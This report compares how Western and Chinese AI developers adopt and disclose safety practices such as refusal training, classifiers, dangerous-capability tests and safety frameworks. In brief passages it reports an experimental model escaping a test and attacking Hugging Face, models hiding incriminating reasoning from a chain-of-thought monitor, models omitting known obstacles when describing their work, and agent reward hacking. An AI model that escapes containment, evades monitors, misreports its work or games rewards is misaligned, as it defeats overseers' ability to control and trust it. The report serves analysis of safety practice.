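# Uneven adoption of AI safety techniques across frontier, open-weight and Chinese developers

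## The developers, the safety techniques and what counts as adoption

Developers of large AI models use a range of techniques to keep those models from helping with serious crime and to make them follow intended rules of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that developers vary widely in which safeguards they apply and how much they disclose about them. Some techniques are also more widely used than others. Almost every state-of-the-art model has been trained to resist hostile prompts, while methods for reading a model's internal workings are rarely used in products.

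Much of the comparison depends on who holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, a connection for other software. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data and code. An open release can't be undone, because deleting the weights from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies that others have made.

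### The developers in late 2026

Four Western laboratories mainly sell access to closed models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI. All except Anthropic have also released the weights of some models. xAI did so for two older models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Google DeepMind released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common scale of capability.

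The other Western firms have less in common. Mistral, based in Paris, became known for its downloadable models. Amazon, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell models mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) treats Amazon's Nova Premier, IBM's Granite 3.3, AI21 Labs' Jamba-1.6 and Writer's Palmyra X5 as their flagship models. Meta is hard to classify. It built its reputation among software developers on Llama, a family of open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Fortune (2026) also reported that Meta trained Muse Spark partly using Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, so even a single model can draw on more than one group of developers.

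DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are the Chinese developers closest to the popular picture of an open Chinese laboratory. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an October round-up of open releases, led with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November, according to state media reports from Xinhua (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026) and People's Daily (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

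Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds those of others. On 16 November, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had withheld the weights of its new flagship. Less than three weeks later, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covered a much smaller model that anyone can download. Alibaba had divided earlier models in the same way. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes three earlier top-tier Qwen models as closed and their less capable counterparts as free to download. But in July, between those closed releases and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba promised to open the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Its policy seems to change from one model to the next.

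Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5 with open weights in February 2026 and then launched GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported. ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot is the most-used AI app in China, has largely kept its models proprietary. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Baidu's move from a closed strategy to releasing the weights of some flagship models. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* reported in summer 2025 that MiniMax and StepFun had also started closed but began releasing open models after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that Tencent attached strict licences to its open language models. These three companies' practices may have changed since then.

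"Open", "Chinese" and "behind the frontier" are therefore separate properties that only partly overlap. Epoch AI's scores for five models show some of the combinations. The top four models all came out in April 2026, and gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Epoch AI capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | closed | 158 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | US | closed | 155 |
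| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | open | 152 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | Alibaba | China | closed | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | open | 141 |

Alibaba's closed-weight model and Moonshot's open-weight model came out on the same day. The difference between their scores is well within the margin of error, so the closed model has no clear lead.

How far open models trail depends on the skill. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months for the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber skills as of October. The UK government's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Individual releases can come closer than the average. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the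 world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a frontier developer is one whose models are at or near the highest general capability available at the time, Moonshot was a frontier developer that month as well as a Chinese and open-weight one.

A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to its safety record. The three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

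### Seven practices

Seven practices cover most of what developers can disclose about safety and outsiders can check.

1. Refusal and preference training. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, a method that researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also write jailbreaks, prompts meant to draw out forbidden help, and train the model to refuse them.
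2. A published behaviour specification. The developer sets down in a public document how the model should behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. Outsiders can then compare the model's conduct with the stated intention.
3. Filtering of hazardous training data. Before the main training run, the developer removes material that would teach dangerous skills, such as certain virology papers. The datasets are so large that some of it usually gets through.
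4. Classifiers on the hosted service. Separate programs screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block those that look harmful. They need extra computing power, and skilled attackers can get past some of them.
5. Dangerous-capability evaluations with results. The developer tests whether the model can materially help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or can act dangerously on its own, and publishes what it found. A bare statement that tests took place does not count.
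6. Outside testing before release. The developer gives a government institute or an independent evaluator access to the model while there is still time to fix problems or delay the launch.
7. A safety framework with thresholds. The developer commits in advance to an if-then rule. If tests show, for example, that a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, then the developer adds security measures, restrictions and real-time monitoring.

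Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards. They change the model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes their effects, but anyone with a copy can undo much of the refusal training by training the model further. Filtering is harder to reverse because the model never learned the filtered material.

Classifiers are system-level safeguards that run on a server beside the model, together with account checks and usage monitoring. A downloaded copy comes without them, though another company that hosts the model can add its own filters. The same open-weight model can thus have several filters on its developer's service and none on a private machine. This difference in protection grows when a program lets the model act as an agent that runs code or opens files. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of the model-sharing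 platform Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it works in an isolated environment. Whoever runs a downloaded model makes those decisions.

The other four practices are documents and procedures. A specification affects a downloaded model only through the training done before release. Test results describe the model on the day of release and may no longer hold for a copy that someone has retrained. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that developers should run the same tests on open-weight models as on closed ones, plus additional tests to account for how others may modify the weights. Under a framework, a developer can stop a release, but it can't withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. With a closed model, the developer can still tighten filters, suspend accounts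 or withdraw the model after release.

More safeguards can make a model less useful to some users. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in summer 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

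### Four levels of adoption

The claim that a company uses a safety technique can rest on four levels of evidence. At the weakest level, the developer says that it uses the technique. At the second, the developer explains how it does so in enough detail for a specialist to judge. At the third, a published result shows what the technique achieved. At the strongest level, people outside the company have tested the effect and confirmed it.

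Data filtering illustrates the difference between a statement, an explanation and a result. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said that it had kept training data for defensive cyber tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data aimed at boosting attack skills. As Stan reports it, this is only a statement. An explanation would include how much data Alibaba removed and how it told the two kinds apart, which must have been difficult because finding a flaw is the first step in both defence and attack. A result might compare the attack-skill scores of a model trained on the full data and one trained on the filtered data.

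OpenAI went further with gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues cite it as a release that used some of the newer protections for open weights, a set that includes data filtering. OpenAI reported that versions it deliberately retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its "high" capability threshold. This published result concerns the model as a whole and does not isolate the filter's effect. The versions could have stayed below the threshold because the filter worked or because the model was not capable enough to cross it anyway.

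Although gpt-oss has fewer system-level protections than Qwen4-Max, outsiders can more easily check its model-level protections because its weights are open. Anyone with the skill and computing power can download gpt-oss and repeat the retraining without asking OpenAI. Outsiders can query Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API, but they cannot retrain it without Alibaba's permission.

These levels grade the public evidence and not the conduct behind it. A company might filter its data with great care and publish nothing.

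### Adoption as evidence of progress

A safety technique protects people only once developers use it. When a company builds one into a product despite the computing, engineering time or lost usefulness involved, it has presumably concluded that the technique has some effect. People who follow the field therefore treat adoption as a sign that safety research is making progress. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) highlighted that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12, but added that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain.

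The 12 companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. They include five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2026, six of the 13 in Stanford CRFM's transparency index, and none of the 19 Chinese laboratories that Interconnects ranked for their open releases. The same count can therefore fairly be described as "most leading developers", "under half" or "no Chinese developer", depending on the comparison set. The choice of index also determines which developers are overlooked. Moonshot is in neither the nine nor the 13, despite the success of Kimi K3.

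Counting adoption by model can give a different result from counting by company. A count of companies includes Alibaba once, but a count of models should include Qwen4-Max and Qwen4-35B-A3B separately, because filters on Alibaba's own service can cover every use of Qwen4-Max, which is closed, but only some uses of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is open. Modified versions complicate the count further. As of March 2026, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to figures relayed by Xinhua.

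A count of users would come closest to measuring who is protected, but it is the hardest to make. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, Xinhua reports, but downloads don't show how many people use a model, because one automated system can download the same file many times. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. People's Daily puts the use of Chinese models there at 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November, or about 17 trillion a day. The same article puts use within China at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, about 30 times as much. OpenRouter therefore captures only a small part of total use, and it excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT or Doubao through the company's own app.

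Usage on OpenRouter shows what many independent software developers pick when they have the choice. In August 2026, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese-built and open-weight. A safeguard that only the closed Western laboratories used could have covered at most three of those ten.

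## What Western developers publish about their safety training and safeguards

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of Google's promises, they also agreed to disclose what their models can and can't do and to be open about how they assess risks. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, but not AI21 Labs or Writer.

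Most of these signatories later published a framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having done so, and Amazon is among the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues counted in 2025. That count does not include IBM or Mistral, and in July 2026 the Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. Companies that publish a framework don't necessarily follow it. The Institute records xAI's framework as substantially implemented and OpenAI's as still in progress, but xAI's higher rating is based on its own survey answer.

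System cards, which some companies call model cards, contain firmer evidence. Developers publish them with their models to report each model's tests, risks and safeguards.

### Refusals, behaviour rules and training data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, describes its refusal training at length. OpenAI trains the model to resist jailbreaks written by automated attackers. For biology, it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers that monitor the model, so a trick that beats one is less likely to beat the other. It also taught Astra a second, stricter set of refusals for biology and cybersecurity. This behaviour is in the weights, but OpenAI switches it on from outside the model for accounts it considers risky.

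To measure the effect, OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against Astra without its usual filters. Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of the cyber attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59.0%. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had told the attackers to defeat its past models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's scores are more informative, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. The extra caution made unnecessary refusals slightly more common. Astra avoided them in 97.8% of harmless biology cases, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

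OpenAI has also published less flattering results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's card for its next models. In the card, OpenAI reported that the new models had lost some resistance to jailbreaks and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. It also reported that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

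Anthropic publishes many results but says less about the training behind them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among what Anthropic did not disclose for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, despite a lengthy system card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the later November card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful changes to the summary of training. The rest of that card covers much more, including harmful requests, honesty, cheating during training, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

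Google DeepMind spreads its disclosures over several documents, so readers have to consult more than one model's card for the whole picture. The company says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it intends its cards to provide essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Some cards are short. In the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for example, the company says it is continually working to improve resistance to jailbreaks, then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and acceptable use.

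Refusal training requires a standard of behaviour, and laboratories differ in how much of theirs they publish. OpenAI calls its standard the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution for Claude. The Future of Life Institute singles out Anthropic for continuously publishing both its specifications and its system prompts, which are the instructions a company gives a hosted model before the user types anything.

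OpenAI checks its model against one part of the Model Spec, the principles on teenagers. It turned these principles into stricter policies on matters such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and trained Astra to follow them when a user is probably under 18. It then tested Astra in six categories, using difficult cases drawn largely from real conversations, and reports that Astra did better than Sol in all six. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the test and graded the answers, so the result has no outside confirmation.

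Developers disclose the least about their training data. For Astra, OpenAI says only that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It had said slightly more nine months earlier, in its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which listed three broad sources: the public internet, material from partner companies, and information from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI also attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in the mix of training data, but its overview doesn't explain what changed.

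The passage on Astra's data doesn't mention hazardous material. OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025. Their model card says that OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI may well use similar filters on its current models, but if so, it has told the public less about filtering for its most capable closed model than for an older open one. Even Alibaba's brief statement about removing attack-related data from Qwen4-Max is more informative on this point than the Astra card.

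### Safeguards around the hosted models

The filters around Astra work in stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the kind of risk the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For some uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers that read patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. When those patterns suggest harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer until a separate check finishes.

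OpenAI added another monitor to detect harm that users didn't ask for. It reads the model's chain of thought, the notes the model writes before and between its actions, and compares them with what the user wanted. The monitor can pause the conversation if an agent starts to delete files or transfer sensitive data without permission. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

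Anthropic's product line shows more directly how much protection can come from outside the weights. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as two configurations with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its additional safeguards block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through verification programmes for life sciences and cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI runs similar programmes for vetted biologists and security specialists.

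The public can't see where the companies set the controls. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. It says the thresholds for acting against an account vary between products and will keep changing, but gives no figures. It also withholds the three attack scenarios it used to design its protections against biological and chemical misuse, although it showed them to selected outsiders.

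This secrecy is reasonable because an attacker who knew exactly what triggers a block could stay just below the threshold. But it also means readers can't tell a strict filter from a lax one. OpenAI partly made up for this by giving outside testers more access than ordinary users have. The testers could see which stage of the system had blocked a request, which made it easier to search for weak points.

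Disclosing a safeguard in a system card doesn't guarantee that users know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's card described a safeguard aimed at requests related to the development of frontier AI models, but users had no visible sign of it. The card was so long that most of the people affected would probably never have read it. According to a Wired report relayed by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, there was an outcry from people who feared that the policy could sabotage AI researchers' work, and Anthropic then apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

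### Dangerous-capability tests and the decisions based on them

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of concern, High and Critical. In biology, High covers helping a novice work with a known pathogen, and Critical covers helping an expert work on a new one. In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, which means it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

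OpenAI supports this rating with fairly specific results. In a test on a hardened operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, built a working attack that gave it greater control of the machine. OpenAI left out the product names and attack details because some systems may still be vulnerable. This omission is easy to defend, and readers lose little from it.

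A missing threshold is more of a problem. OpenAI tested whether Astra could speed up AI research by giving it 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI judged to be below its "indicative threshold" for the High level, but the text doesn't give a number for that threshold. Two months later, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it.

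Anthropic's biology tests raise the same difficulty. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams to work on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without Mythos would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold.

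Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic didn't say what result would have changed it. The objection seems right. The 15 days and the 3 out of 10 are both informative but support different conclusions, and an outsider can't tell how Anthropic weighed them. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* gives a good general standard, which is that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. When part of that reasoning is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement.

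Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, detect when a model reaches them, and prepare protections in advance. According to its frontier safety page, the company publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to work out how the model might help someone cause mass harm. The report says its estimates of the harm are highly uncertain because there is so little history to go on.

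These tests have also differed in depth. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared models from mid-2025. It found more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4, reported in high detail, and described Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published quantitative results and said where their models stood under their own frameworks.

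All three laboratories involve outsiders, but they describe the arrangements in varying detail. OpenAI says that SecureBio tested biological safeguards, Irregular tested cyber skills, and Gray Swan tested resistance to agent hijacking. It also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks. The Mythos 5.2 card has sections on work by METR, an independent evaluator, and by the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when to do so.

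Publishing a threshold also doesn't determine who acts on it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from being able to overrule the group. The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

### Models in use inside the companies

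Laboratory staff often use a model before the public does, and some models are never released publicly. Until recently, outsiders learned little about the safeguards on this internal use. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, giving staff broad access.

By September, OpenAI said it had introduced such a step. After the experimental model's attack on Hugging Face that summer, it tightened the controls on training and testing. It then encrypted the stored copies of Astra, began monitoring all the model's tool use, and set the monitoring system to page people who can stop the work. New models now have to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes them widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Managing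 frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containment during research, internal use, external release and the disclosure of incidents.

Anthropic instead publishes an extended argument for safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks the argument into numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report has a separate section on the argument's limitations and an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use, including evaluations of that monitoring. It also covers unreleased models, and it refers to one of the two main models it analyzes only as "Model 2". Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports and explains the scope of the redactions.

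The format makes it easier to see where someone disagrees. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous risk report. A company that can change a threshold between reports has some freedom to decide what counts as crossing it, even when it announces the change.

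### xAI's uneven record

xAI belongs with these laboratories by nationality, resources and ambition, so its record is a good test of whether Western frontier developers disclose more as a matter of course. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 with no system card. The company claimed to have carried out internal evaluations, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, but it had not published them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date of 20 August, weeks after the launch.

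xAI was not the only company to publish late. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card that spring. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", and a week later there was still no card. In both cases the company said that it had done the work, and nobody outside could check.

xAI's disclosure then improved. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it explains that it trained the model on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests. It also describes input filters for bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, and says that it trained them on a mix of synthetic and real data. The card covers an internal refusal test as well. That test consists of single requests, so it can't show what happens when a user works towards a forbidden answer over several messages.

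A month later, xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it says complies with California's law on transparency in frontier AI. In April, it published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, with methods and results for each. Judging by the card's headings alone, xAI had nearly caught up with the other laboratories.

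xAI changed the emphasis again in its Grok 4.5 card, where it says the document's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities so that people know where it is most useful. It adds that it doesn't restrict any legitimate use and never silently switches users to a weaker model. xAI repeats the promise about switching in the Grok 4.6 card. Some customers will value these commitments, but readers learn little from them about protection against misuse. Meanwhile, on its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed cards for every frontier model, including safety evaluations.

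The Future of Life Institute found larger gaps in the work behind xAI's documents. It saw no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, no procedure that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's status as a Western frontier laboratory seems to predict that it will eventually publish a model card and a safety framework, but it is a much poorer guide to what they contain.

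### Open weights and optional guard models

Many developers of open-weight models offer a guard model, a classifier that labels harmful requests and answers, as a separate download. The deployer, the person or company running the main model, can use software that sends each request to the guard first and can block it if the guard labels it harmful. Other requests go to the main model, and the guard can then check the answers in the same way. The main model runs without the guard unless the deployer writes the connecting code, pays for the extra computing and decides what to block.

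Meta did much to establish this arrangement. It released the first Llama Guard in 2023 and a new version alongside Llama 4 in April 2025. The Llama 4 weights include the refusals that Meta trained into the model, but developers choose whether to add Llama Guard. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta tells developers not to use the model in isolation and recommends additional guardrails. This advice is sensible, but it leaves deployers to add the guardrails, and Meta can't know how many do.

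Because Muse Spark is closed, Meta can run such filters itself. It also published a Safety & Preparedness Report for the model, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines alongside system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing risks in more detail in its framework and with offering bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. Meta has therefore taken on more responsibility for safeguards as it has moved away from open weights.

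OpenAI likewise warned in the gpt-oss model card that developers might need to add their own protections to match those on its hosted models. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that checks content against a policy the deployer writes.

OpenAI says that the slower of the two filtering models around Astra, one of its closed models, is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Deployers can therefore download a model similar to one that OpenAI uses in its own defences. The download doesn't include the policies, the account monitoring or the staff who review suspicious users.

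Shieldstral, from Mistral, is another guard model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes it as a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It is separate from Mistral's main models and does not change their weights, so someone who downloads Mistral Large 4, the company's major release of October 2026, has to install and run Shieldstral separately to get its screening.

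IBM offers Granite Guardian, a family of guard models, for use with its Granite models or with other companies' models. Amazon sells configurable filters, called Guardrails, through its cloud service. In December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, and customers who run Ergo on their own machines don't get the cloud filters automatically.

Larger companies aren't always more open about safety. Two smaller firms, AI21 Labs and Writer, submitted their own reports for Stanford CRFM's transparency index, as did IBM, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Stanford's team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. AI21 releases the weights of its Jamba models, while Writer mainly provides its Palmyra models as a hosted service. Submitting a report doesn't mean a company tests its models for severe harm, but the case for such tests is weaker when those models are well behind the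 frontier.

### The seven practices compared

The table uses the first three levels of adoption: the developer says it uses a practice, explains how, or publishes results. For a framework, "results" means a published decision about a named model. Each entry is a minimum, because a company may have published more elsewhere. No entry reaches the fourth level, outside confirmation, because a company chooses which outside tests to include in its own documents.

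| Developer | Refusal training | Behaviour specification | Hazardous-data filtering | Classifiers | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | results | explains | not found | explains | results | results | results |
| OpenAI | results | results for teen rules | not found for GPT-6 Astra; says for gpt-oss | results; add-on for open models | results | results | results |
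| Google DeepMind | says | – | – | – | results | says | results |
| xAI | results | – | – | explains | results | – | explains |
| Meta | says | – | – | add-on for Llama | – | – | explains |
| Mistral | – | – | – | add-on | – | – | not found |
| Amazon | – | – | – | add-on | – | – | explains |
| IBM | – | – | – | add-on | – | – | not found |
| AI21 Labs, Writer | – | – | – | – | – | – | not found |

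"Add-on" means the deployer has to install or switch on the protection. "Not found" means the relevant documents or surveys showed no sign of the practice, though the company may follow it privately. A dash means the practice was not assessed for that developer, so the dashes in the lower rows are not evidence of weaker safety.

Describing a practice as "not done" would require stronger evidence, usually a statement from the company itself. OpenAI has made such a statement about a narrower safeguard. It says it doesn't apply its new misalignment monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for software developers, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

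## What Chinese developers publish about their safety training and safeguards

Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with each major open-weight model. They tend to explain the architecture and training in more detail than closed Western laboratories do, but most give safety much less space. Outsiders have to gather the remaining safety information from model pages, separate papers and news reports.

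The companies also differ in how readily they answer questions. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports for the 2025 transparency index, so the Stanford CRFM team wrote them, as it did for some Western companies. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for its summer 2026 index, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

Many leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so this section separates training that changes the weights from filters that run on a company's servers.

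### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 has no section on safety. In it, DeepSeek explains how it trained the model to give answers that people prefer, but reports no test of whether V3 refuses harmful requests.

DeepSeek said slightly more in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had trained R1 to be harmless as well as helpful, and it reported that the safety training made the model refuse some questions on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek said it could have scored above 70% without that training. The difference indicates how much the safety training reduced R1's usefulness, but not how many harmful requests R1 refused.

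*Nature* published a fuller account in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers during training. It also tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own set of questions, with and without jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and as superior when DeepSeek's "risk control system" ran alongside it.

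That system is a filter on DeepSeek's service that checks conversations against a list of risky keywords and passes those that match to DeepSeek-V3 for review. Guo and colleagues published the instructions they give V3, so another host could copy this step. Anyone who runs R1 without such a filter gets only the moderate level of protection, and Guo and colleagues warn that further training can weaken even that. People had been downloading R1 for eight months when these results appeared.

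*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyber-attack skills but has not disclosed the evaluations. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were demanding or whether they influenced a release.

These tests matter more for the V4 family, which DeepSeek released in 2026. When Z.ai launched a rival model that August, it published a comparison on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8%. Anthropic puts extra filters around Fable because of its cyber capabilities. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in early June, so it had no public rule for what it would do when a model became this capable.

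Some of DeepSeek's recent safety work aims to reduce reward hacking by AI agents. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a leftover file. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's methods in October 2026.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi released with one of its models had leaks in the logs of earlier code changes. Fixing such tasks changes what the model learns, so downloaded copies keep the benefit. It also makes the model better at its job, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it.

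### Alibaba

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 covers safety mainly as a property of the training data. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value, safety and other attributes, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. It gave no figure for how much it removed as unsafe. "Safety" can refer to anything from pornography to weapons, so this description doesn't show that Alibaba removed hazardous knowledge. Alibaba's later statement about Qwen4-Max was more specific about the aim but also reported no result.

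Alibaba has published much more about its classifiers. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight guard models in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. It trained them on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, and they cover 119 languages and dialects. One version classifies a complete request or answer. Another, called Stream, checks each token as the main model produces it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

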